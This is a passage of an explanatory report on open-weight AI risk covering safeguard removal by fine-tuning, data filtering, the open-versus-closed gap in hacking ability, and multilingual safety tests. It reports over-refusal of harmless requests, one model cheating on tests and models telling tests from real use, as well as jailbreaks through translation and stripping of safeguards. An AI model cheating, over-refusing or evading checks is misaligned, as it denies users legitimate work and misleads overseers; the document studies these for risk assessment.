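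An attacker with more money might also get further than OpenAI's team did. The team's training sets were fairly small and included no newly discovered flaws in real software, and its tools were simple. It also didn't try adding back the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. However, several easy ways of improving performance barely helped. Having the model answer a question many times and taking the most common answer did not help in biology, and none of the extra methods in cybersecurity added more than four percentage points. Nobody has tested what a state with a large research programme could do with gpt-oss.

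METR's review could not settle that question, because OpenAI had limited it to improvements that staff could make within 14 working days. OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, including five of the six most urgent. METR was not asked about attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. For example, a biology start-up might retrain the model heavily for legitimate work and publish the result, which others could then misuse without paying for the training.

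Later tools are even harder to account for. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that newer closed models can be used to increase an existing open-weight model's harmful capabilities, and that the effect grows as the closed models get stronger. A worst-case estimate made on the day of release can therefore become too low even though the published weights stay the same. However, an attacker in December 2026 can start from open-weight models much stronger than gpt-oss, so the conclusion that gpt-oss adds little may be safer now than it was at release. That does not show that the stronger models also add little.

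### The safety gap grows with model size

gpt-oss is one model at one size. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, looked for a pattern across two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The largest had 405 billion weights and the smallest 500 million. The researchers tested each model with its safeguards in place and again after removing them.

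They measured two things. Accuracy is the share of multiple-choice questions that a model answers correctly on harmless topics related to weapons. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that it answers rather than refuses. Multiplying them gives a rough measure of how much dangerous help a user could obtain:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

The safety gap is this figure without safeguards minus the figure with them. Removing the safeguards raised compliance from under 5% in most of the original models to as much as 95%, but hardly changed accuracy. The original safety training had therefore taught the models to withhold knowledge but had not removed it.

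The safety gap widens with size because larger models know more. In the Llama family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. Suppose that removing the safeguards raises compliance from 5% to 95% at both sizes. The safety gap is then 0.55 × 0.90, or about 0.50, for the smallest model and 0.85 × 0.90, or about 0.77, for the largest. With safeguards on, both score below 0.05 and look equally harmless, so a developer that tested only the original versions would miss nearly all of the difference between them.

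These figures are crude. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing would get about 25% right. Correcting for guessing lowers the two gaps in the example to 0.36 and 0.72, which makes the gap grow more steeply with model size. Dombrowski and colleagues also note that a model may do worse on dangerous questions than on the harmless ones used in their place, in which case the measure overstates the danger. They studied only two model families, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist tampering.

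Removing safeguards can also damage a model. One approach lowered the quality of answers to ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though the loss shrank as models got larger. Another had almost no effect on quality, so developers can't count on this damage as protection against attackers.

### Defences added after training

Many researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. Most of their methods train a finished model further, either to strengthen its refusals or to remove certain knowledge, which is called unlearning. The results have been poor. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *TamperBench* that inventors of such defences often claim they resist thousands of steps of hostile training, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples. When other researchers attack them, the best defences last several hundred steps.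 In some models, training on a few dozen examples is enough to undo the refusals.

Hossain and colleagues tampered with 21 open-weight models in nine ways, trying many settings for each combination. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the answers complied and how specific and convincing they were. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that rule, a ruined model could look dangerous because it had stopped refusing. One model's accuracy fell from 59% to 18% when the researchers maximised harmfulness without applying the rule.

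Even with the rule, each model exceeded 0.74 under at least one attack. Most of the models were small, with up to 8 billion weights, but two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion, reached 0.88 and 0.93 in a shorter set of trials. Five of the 21 were versions of a Llama model to which other researchers had added defences. The most effective defence lowered the worst case by only 0.12, and the model with that defence scored about 18% on the general test, compared with about 45% for the undefended version.

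The defences did better against weaker attacks. When the researchers limited the amount of hostile training and tuned one defence to resist it, one model's harmfulness score after the attack dropped from 0.56 to 0.07. That might be enough against a casual user. The tuned defences made little difference against the full-strength version of the same attack.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

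Later training tends to hide a model's dangerous knowledge rather than erase it. A developer can instead try to prevent the model from learning it by removing the relevant documents before training begins. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) with models of 6.9 billion weights, each trained from scratch on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They kept the design the same and varied the data, so they could attribute differences in knowledge to the filtering.

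The filter began with a list of terms that are common in texts on dangerous biology. The strictest version discarded any document containing at least two of them, about 8% of the main collection. In a less strict version, for part of the data, a small AI model checked the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with questions on biology related to weapons. They first had to fix the test, because a model could get 46% of the original questions right by always choosing the longest answer. On a harder format, in which the models couldn't compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge was about as good as the unfiltered model's.

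The filtered models were also more than ten times as resistant to tampering as models with defences added after training. The researchers trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, over as many as 10,000 steps, and these models still had not caught up with the unfiltered one. An attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject, while a model trained to refuse already knows it and only has to be made to answer.

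Ten thousand steps is a demanding test by the field's standards, but a rich attacker could afford far more. The 300 million tokens are about 0.06% of the tokens used in the model's original training. Each attack ran for about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost about $340 even at an assumed price of $10 per chip-hour. The attacker in the gpt-oss study could spend at least a million dollars, roughly 3,000 times as much, although training a larger model also costs more.

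Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens and kept the rest of each document, so that a mostly harmless article could stay in the collection. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to show real weapons-related ability, so they tried to remove medical knowledge instead. In the largest model, filtering tokens worsened performance on medical text as much as cutting the computing power for training by a factor of more than 7,000, compared with a factor of about 30 for filtering whole documents.

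The researchers also compared filtering with unlearning by measuring how much medical text an attacker needed to restore each model's normal performance. At the largest size, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as much as the unlearned one, while the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much. Relative to the amount of original training, all the defences became easier to undo as models grew, but unlearning weakened fastest. It is unknown whether filtering's advantage over unlearning persists in models hundreds of times larger.

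The gpt-oss study shows that a developer can filter its training data and get no visible protection. OpenAI reused an earlier model's filters for dangerous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that was trained without those cuts. This does not contradict O'Brien and colleagues' result, because half of a large dataset may still be plenty to learn from, and the two models differed in other ways.

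*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the results of filtering data depend on how developers filter and what they are trying to remove. Filtering appears to work for broad scientific fields. It works less well for general tendencies, such as producing abusive text, and for narrow topics that a model can piece together from neighbouring ones. Cybersecurity is particularly difficult because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed, so their filters are hard to compare.

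### When the user supplies the missing information

A filtered model lacks certain facts but can still use them when they appear in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and tested filtered models with and without the summaries. The models did badly without them, but when given the relevant summary, they could find and use the answer. A user could supply such text directly or connect the model to a search tool.

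Removing the ability to read biology papers would also make the model useless to many doctors and students. If a search engine can find the missing text, a malicious user could read it without the model's help. The model adds danger mainly when understanding, combining or applying the material is harder than finding it. Filtering therefore protects best where the information is hard to find or is spread across too many documents to include with each question.

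Combining filtering with a defence called circuit breaking is a partial remedy. Circuit breaking trains a finished model so that its internal processing is disrupted on dangerous subjects. The combination made the models worse at using the supplied summaries, but every defence failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and gave them the summaries. They also tried teaching models false biology to confuse an attacker, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. In some cases the false biology improved the models' scores on the dangerous topics.

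The same weakness can be useful in a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights and store it in a separate database, which the model could access only for trusted users. Publishing the weights would then not expose the database, though anyone with similar documents could build a substitute.

### Losing safeguards by accident

Hossain and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on harmless data raised the models' harmfulness scores while leaving their general abilities almost intact, though it did less damage than deliberate attacks. After this training, one of the specially defended models had an average harmfulness score of 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended version, but the same defence made almost no difference against deliberate attacks.

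O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, and the model recovered knowledge that this defence had suppressed. The models trained on filtered data did not change their scores on dangerous biology, because the articles covered other subjects and did not teach them the missing material. Filtering protects much better against accidents than against a determined attacker who has the right texts.

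Dombrowski and colleagues describe a well-meaning developer who accidentally weakens a model's safeguards while adapting it, then publishes it or offers it through an API. A malicious user then finds that the model no longer refuses harmful requests. Safety tests run by the model's original developer are weak evidence of how the adapted version behaves. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model would have to repeat those tests on its own copy, so it needs to know that the problem exists.

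### From altered models to real attackers

Researchers who strip a model's safeguards in an experiment prove that it can be done with their skills and budget, but a failed attempt proves much less, since someone else may try a better method later. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who told a Canadian parliamentary hearing that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Casper and colleagues go further for open weights. They write that enough data and training can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make the attack more expensive.

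Zhang complains that developers often leave the attacker vague. He proposes that they specify six things before testing: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, equipment and other infrastructure, money, and time. The gpt-oss team specified some of these, so its result can be said to cover an attacker with millions of dollars but not a large state programme. Many other results are reported without even that much detail. A defence that survives 500 steps of training might stop a casual amateur but delay a professional team by only a few hours, so the developer needs to know which attacker it is worried about.

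The tests also stop well short of actual harm. Choosing the right answer about a virus is much easier than growing one, and a capture-the-flag challenge has no security staff watching for intruders. Most of the biology tests use harmless stand-ins, partly because publishing a realistic set of dangerous questions and answers would be a risk in itself. A model can therefore look more dangerous in tests than it would be in use. But Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests could also miss dangerous abilities.

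Laboratory experiments also cannot measure how many people would try to misuse an altered model. Tse and colleagues think the risk of misuse of the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning these models takes substantial computing power and expertise. The barrier is lower for smaller models and for people who use copies that others have already altered. To estimate the number of attackers, researchers need records of what people do with published models. Those records are incomplete, and Özcan and colleagues warn against treating the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety.

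There is still no agreed method for estimating an open-weight model's worst behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends testing these models under malicious fine-tuning but says it remains unclear how to make such estimates rigorously under realistic tampering. A developer can at least state how much it spent trying to elicit that behaviour, which attackers it had in mind and what score would have stopped the release. For gpt-oss, OpenAI published at least an outline of the first two but not the score.

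## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

A developer that knows the worst its model can do still has to compare that with what downloadable models can already do. The capability gap, which is the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones on a given set of tests, limits how much publishing a model's weights can add. If the gap is six months and the developer of the most capable closed model published its weights today, the public would get its capabilities about six months before other open models would probably have provided them. A developer with a less capable model would add only that model's lead over the best open one. The gap also determines how long a head start defenders can get.

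If a closed model reaches a level of skill in February and an open-weight model matches it in June, the gap is four months on the day of the open release. If no better open model has appeared by September, the gap has grown to seven months. The four-month figure is more useful to defenders because it measures how long they had before the ability became public.

### The British study of July 2026

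The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made its first public estimate of the gap in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

The institute gave the models 70 narrow tasks that each require a particular skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest 18 suit a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest eight need a security expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models from four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

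The other main test, "The Last Ones", was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the strongest models even when new.

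AISI put the overall gap at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The new estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, whose result on the network implies a gap of more than 7 months.

The open models were also much cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. One run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers, so real costs may differ. At those prices, an attacker could make about 70 attempts on the network with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help if the model sometimes succeeds, but not if it never gets past a certain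 step.

AISI has fewer network tests than narrow tasks, so it treats the network result as weaker evidence. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or just loses track of a long plan. The institute made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The study showed only how fast open models had caught up with the closed models of the previous winter. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded, and nobody knew in July how soon an open model would repeat them.

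### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in official tests

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's counterpart, came to almost the same conclusion about GLM-5.2. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which put it four months behind. In general ability it was similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which put it six months behind.

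To combine many tests into one scale, CAISI borrowed a method that examiners use to compare students. It assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model whose ability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ) has an even chance of solving it. CAISI estimates both values from the results of many models on many tasks, then scales them so that an extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten, which would raise an even chance to 91%. The method reduces each model to a single number, which can mislead if the model is good at one part of hacking and bad at another.

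ExploitBench, one of the tests that CAISI used, shows such a difference. It contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a flawed version and the official fix, and must build the most powerful attack it can. It earns marks for each stage, from crashing the program to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

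GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to build exploits for ten of the flaws without stating a criminal purpose.

On 23 July, four days before Moonshot AI released Kimi K3's weights, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint study of the model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that the leading US models, which the institutes did not name, averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the US models did so on an average of 20.

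On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the strongest US models did so in six or seven. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive work in either test.

The most relevant comparison for Moonshot's decision was with GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download. On average, Kimi K3 scored eight points higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench and completed six more steps on the network. Its one complete attack may matter more than those averages, because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. The institutes called their findings preliminary, partly because they estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone.

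### Level on one benchmark, behind on two others

In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 with scores that seemed to show almost no gap. The table gives some of Z.ai's published results, including those for two leading closed models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (score, %) | 77.2 | 80.0 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
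| ExploitBench (score, %) | 24.4 | 32.2 | 54.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym (tasks solved out of 869, six-hour limit) | 39 | 70 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

According to Axios, CyberGym tests how well a model finds known security flaws, while ExploitBench tests whether it can turn a flaw into a working attack. A model can match the leaders at finding flaws but be well behind them at exploiting them. GLM-5.2 had already shown this pattern. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found it on a par with leading US models at investigating incidents and discovering flaws.

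CyberGym also distinguishes less well between strong models. GLM-5.3 scored only seven points more than GLM-5.2 on it, but 30 points more on ExploitBench. GLM-5.3's lead over Fable 5 on CyberGym is about 11 tasks out of 1,507 in a single run, which could easily be luck.

Small differences in skill can produce large differences in success over a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the model fails if it gets any of them wrong. A model that completes each step 98% of the time finishes the attack 52% of the time, and one that completes each step 95% of the time finishes only 19% of the time. Real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often retry them, but the arithmetic helps explain why AISI found a wider gap on the network than on narrow tasks. Clark suggests in *Import AI 465* that the gap may also be wider because open models generalise less well than their scores imply, and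 that Kimi K3 in particular looks tuned to popular benchmarks. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with these developers.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a third explanation, though it is only a hypothesis. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on those answers would pick up general coding skill but learn little about building exploits. GLM-5.3's gains suggest that developers can close that part of the gap in other ways. Z.ai started from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and says all the gains came from later training, including practice on cyber tasks in controlled environments.

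Z.ai took about two months to more than double the exploit score. Another well-funded group could in principle have trained GLM-5.2's public weights in a similar way, so the June tests probably understated what publishing those weights had made possible.

### From GLM-5.3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Z.ai's scores for its own model fit what others found. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could. Abdullahi describes the results as close in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (2026). Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, so an open model took about four months to approach it, at least in building exploits.

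Two government bodies found GLM-5.3 unusually capable, as did Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in making an open rival look dangerous. In September, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

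The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but still trailed the leaders, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions, as *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports. Cheating can inflate a score, so testers have to check how a model reached its answer. Z.ai says it removed the records of past code changes from its CyberGym tests and blocked most websites to prevent cheating.

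In October, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models were 6 to 7 months behind closed ones in hacking ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, based this on an index that combines several hacking tests, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the figure as comparing "today's best open-weight model" with the closed models of 6 to 7 months before. If Epoch counted back from October, two months after GLM-5.3's release, its estimate implies a gap of 4 to 5 months at release, which is close to the four months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3.

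Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) found that the model matched a closed Anthropic model from June on three new simulated networks. The gap was about four months to the hosted launch and five to the release of the weights, and AISI concluded that it had "broadly held".

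Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 never did. With so few attempts, these differences do not show that Kimi is better. Each successful attack with Kimi cost about $42.

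Neither model broke into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network, which has stronger security and no route deliberately left open. A week earlier, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had reported that two new OpenAI models broke in on every completed run. Open models were therefore still months behind in December. But they could do things that no publicly available model, open or closed, could do a year before, so open models can become more dangerous even if the gap stays constant.

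### How much defenders can do in the time

Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through its Project Glasswing programme. Fasano and colleagues write that these organisations found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. Finding a flaw protects users only once the software's maker has written a fix and users have installed it, and both steps take up some of the four to seven months.

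A published fix can help attackers. Mozilla posts corrections to the Firefox browser's source code some time before the corrected version reaches users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, had GLM-5.3 study such corrections and work out what they repaired. It built working attacks on six recent Firefox releases before the fixes had reached users, and the attack needed about $1,000 of computing. A victim would only have to load a web page for the attacker to read files and steal saved passwords. Software makers can respond by shortening the delay between posting a fix and delivering it.

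Under Commey's formula, the narrower gap would lower the defenders' chance of finishing first from a little over 60% to about half. This assumes that their head start shrinks from seven months to four, and that defenders again need about five months and attackers just over a year.

Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks open-weight models will probably gain the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027. If so, defenders have between a few weeks and a year to prepare for open-weight models that can break into a network like Zero Energy.

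### General ability and biology

Estimates of the gap in general ability depend heavily on the choice of tests. In CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one set of competition mathematics problems and Mythos Preview scored 99.5%, both so near the maximum that the test could hardly show a difference. On PortBench, where a model rewrites a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. PortBench is not public, so developers can't train on it. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own unpublished software test.

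Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring every generation of models with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the period in which it was made. On an old test, open models seem to catch up once the leading models can score no higher. Testers can avoid this by adding harder tasks as models improve, as AISI did with its new networks.

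No comparable official estimate exists for biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the US models, but it did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result reflects the model's safeguards rather than its skill. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its hacking tests.

OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3, a closed model released four months earlier, gives only a rough idea of the gap between open and closed models in biology in 2025, and both models are now old. A developer deciding in December 2026 whether to publish a model with strong biological skills has no reliable figure for how far the model is ahead of other open models.

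### What these tests leave out

"The Last Ones" has no human defenders who could cut off a suspicious machine, no security software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI's newer networks are somewhat more realistic. The first has antivirus software on every machine and blocks weaker login methods, according to *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026). It still has no human defenders, and AISI says success there does not necessarily mean a model could break into a well-defended network.

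CAISI also tested the models under conditions that few attackers face. To measure the closed models' full ability, it switched off their hosted filters, which the public cannot do. It left the open models' trained-in safeguards in place, although anyone with the weights can remove them. The practical gap between open and closed models is therefore smaller for a criminal without special access than the scores suggest. The scores are a better guide for a security team with trusted access to an unfiltered model.

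An attacker could improve an open model's results further by training it for a particular purpose or using it with other models. Lebovic (2026), in *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, tested two open models on ten simulated break-ins. DeepSeek V4 Pro was weaker than GLM-5.1 but approached the problems differently, so the two could do more together than either could alone. A developer that tests only its own model will miss this effect.

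A capability score also does not predict how many people will use a model. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2 Thinking scored higher than gpt-oss on one of two hacking tests and on a software engineering test. Yet CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many Hugging Face downloads as gpt-oss in the first month after each model's release.

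## Tests of models in new languages and local settings

The hacking tests compare different models, but a developer entering a new country has to compare how the same model performs with existing users and with new ones. The quicker method is to give the model the same requests in several languages. Watching people use it in a new place takes longer, but it also reveals failures that have little to do with language.

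### Refusals in other languages

*SomaliBench Eval* (2026) recounts that in 2023 Yong and colleagues got past GPT-4's safeguards by translating harmful requests into languages with little training data. GPT-4 is long out of date, but researchers still find large gaps between languages. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, reports that refusal rates for equivalent requests fell from about 90% in English to 35–55% in four of those languages.

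Government AI institutes from eight countries and the European Union found a smaller gap between English and nine other languages when they tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). They started with about 700 English prompts on crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), and translation added over 6,000 more. Human reviewers judged 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Every language came within about 10 to 15 percentage points of English.

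Jailbreaks were the most effective attacks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable replies to only about half of them, so even a language with plenty of training data can be weakly protected. English was not always the safest language. On privacy, one model scored 8 points lower in English than in its best other language, and the other scored 14 points lower.

More recent models vary widely. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested open-weight models with 200 harmful requests and versions of them in 60 languages. Some versions mentioned local people, groups or events. The researchers also wrote harmless requests in nearly the same words to check whether models refused too much.

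| Model | Unsafe answers, original English (%) | Unsafe answers, translated (%) | Unsafe answers, with local details (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 31.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| Apertus 8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 11.9 | 4.6 |

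Olmo had a perfect score in English but the worst score of any model after translation. Llama's own worst score was in English. Qwen and gpt-oss were safe in nearly every language, but gpt-oss also refused almost a third of the harmless requests. Native or fluent speakers thought some of those requests weren't harmless, so the last column may overstate how often models refuse harmless requests. The translated prompts also replaced some details of the originals, so language wasn't the only thing that changed. Gemma did better after translation on the first set of requests but worse on a second set of 500. A developer therefore can't tell from an English score whether a model will do better or worse after translation, or by how much.

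*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models on 500 prompts about subjects such as caste, religion and politics in each of 12 South Asian languages. The share of unsafe replies ranged from 1% for Grok-3 to almost 50% for Qwen 1.5, an old, small model. Mistral 7B refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi, which would make it useless to many Punjabi speakers.

In their tests, a model's replies fell into the same category in all 12 languages for only 12.8% of prompts. This is less inconsistent than it sounds, because a single different reply is enough to break the match. If a model gave its usual kind of reply 85% of the time in each language, independently of the others, all 12 would match only 14% of the time (0.85¹²).

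Developers' own tests cover fewer languages. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. The model avoided helping 94.67% of the time through the API and 99.53% of the time with the standing instructions that Anthropic gives its chatbot. These figures are averages over all seven languages, so they can hide a weak result in one. If each language had the same number of prompts, 99.53% could mean that the model failed 0.1% of the time in six languages and 2.7% of the time in the seventh.

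### Why safeguards weaken in translation

One cause is a lack of training data, because a model that handles a language poorly may fail to detect a dangerous request in it. Even widely spoken languages can lack usable text. Farsi has over 60 million native speakers but few resources for language technology. When Vij and colleagues' reviewers wrote to one model in Cantonese, it replied in English half the time and in Mandarin 42% of the time. When a model was asked in Telugu about a man's family, it produced an incoherent story about a film star, partly in English.

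A model can also look safe because it misunderstands a prompt. In one French test, a model was told to avoid discussing space travel and then asked to decode a hidden question about the moon landing. It passed because it mistakenly decoded the question as one about the world's largest country.

A second cause is that developers do most of their safety training in English. A model has to detect that a request is harmful and then refuse it. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), which studied three small open-weight models and 23 languages, attributes the failures to the second step. If that is right, a model may detect the harm in a Somali request but fail to refuse because it learned to refuse mainly in English. Larger models may work differently.

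Training experiments by Neuwinger and colleagues fit this explanation. The researchers gave a small Llama model extra safety training in 44 languages, and its rate of unsafe answers across 60 languages fell from 15.9% to 2.0%. In their experiments, safety improved almost as much in languages missing from the training as in those it included, which would be surprising if the models had to learn what was harmful separately in each language. The training also lowered the Llama model's score on a school mathematics test from 84.0% to 68.5%.

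Most of these tests leave out the host's filters, so a finished product may fail less often than the bare model. But filters tuned in English can also work less well in other languages.

### Harms that exist only locally

A translated test checks for the harms its writers had in mind. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, started from local knowledge instead. For its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, looked for biased answers from four models. Red teaming means deliberately searching for a model's failures.

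The experts first chose the prejudices that mattered most in each country. The Indian experts added caste to the common list, and the South Korean experts added physical appearance. They then wrote prompts as ordinary users would, without trying to trick the models. They reported 2,209 failures, and trained reviewers accepted 1,335 of them. About 86% of the accepted failures took only one prompt. Flattering questions, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people, were particularly likely to produce failures.

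About 69% of the accepted failures were in regional languages and 31% in English. These are shares of the failures found and do not measure how often the models failed in each language. IMDA acknowledges that the testers' fluency affected the split. The exercise is better evidence of what kinds of bias exist than of how common they are.

Neuwinger and colleagues found that local details in a request lowered the rate of unsafe answers for most models. But when they kept the rest of the wording fixed, the local and general versions shared fewer than half of the requests that drew unsafe answers. A developer that tested only the general versions would have missed many of the failures.

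Laws also differ between countries. One prompt in the institutes' exercise treated copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as a breach of copyright. A Canadian reviewer pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so a model had no copyright reason to refuse there. The opposite mistake, accepting an answer that is wrong for the user's country, is more worrying. A model could give a voter another country's election rules, or give someone in crisis a helpline number that doesn't work where they live. The reply might be fluent and polite, and only someone who knew the right answer would mark it wrong.

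### When the grader misses the failure

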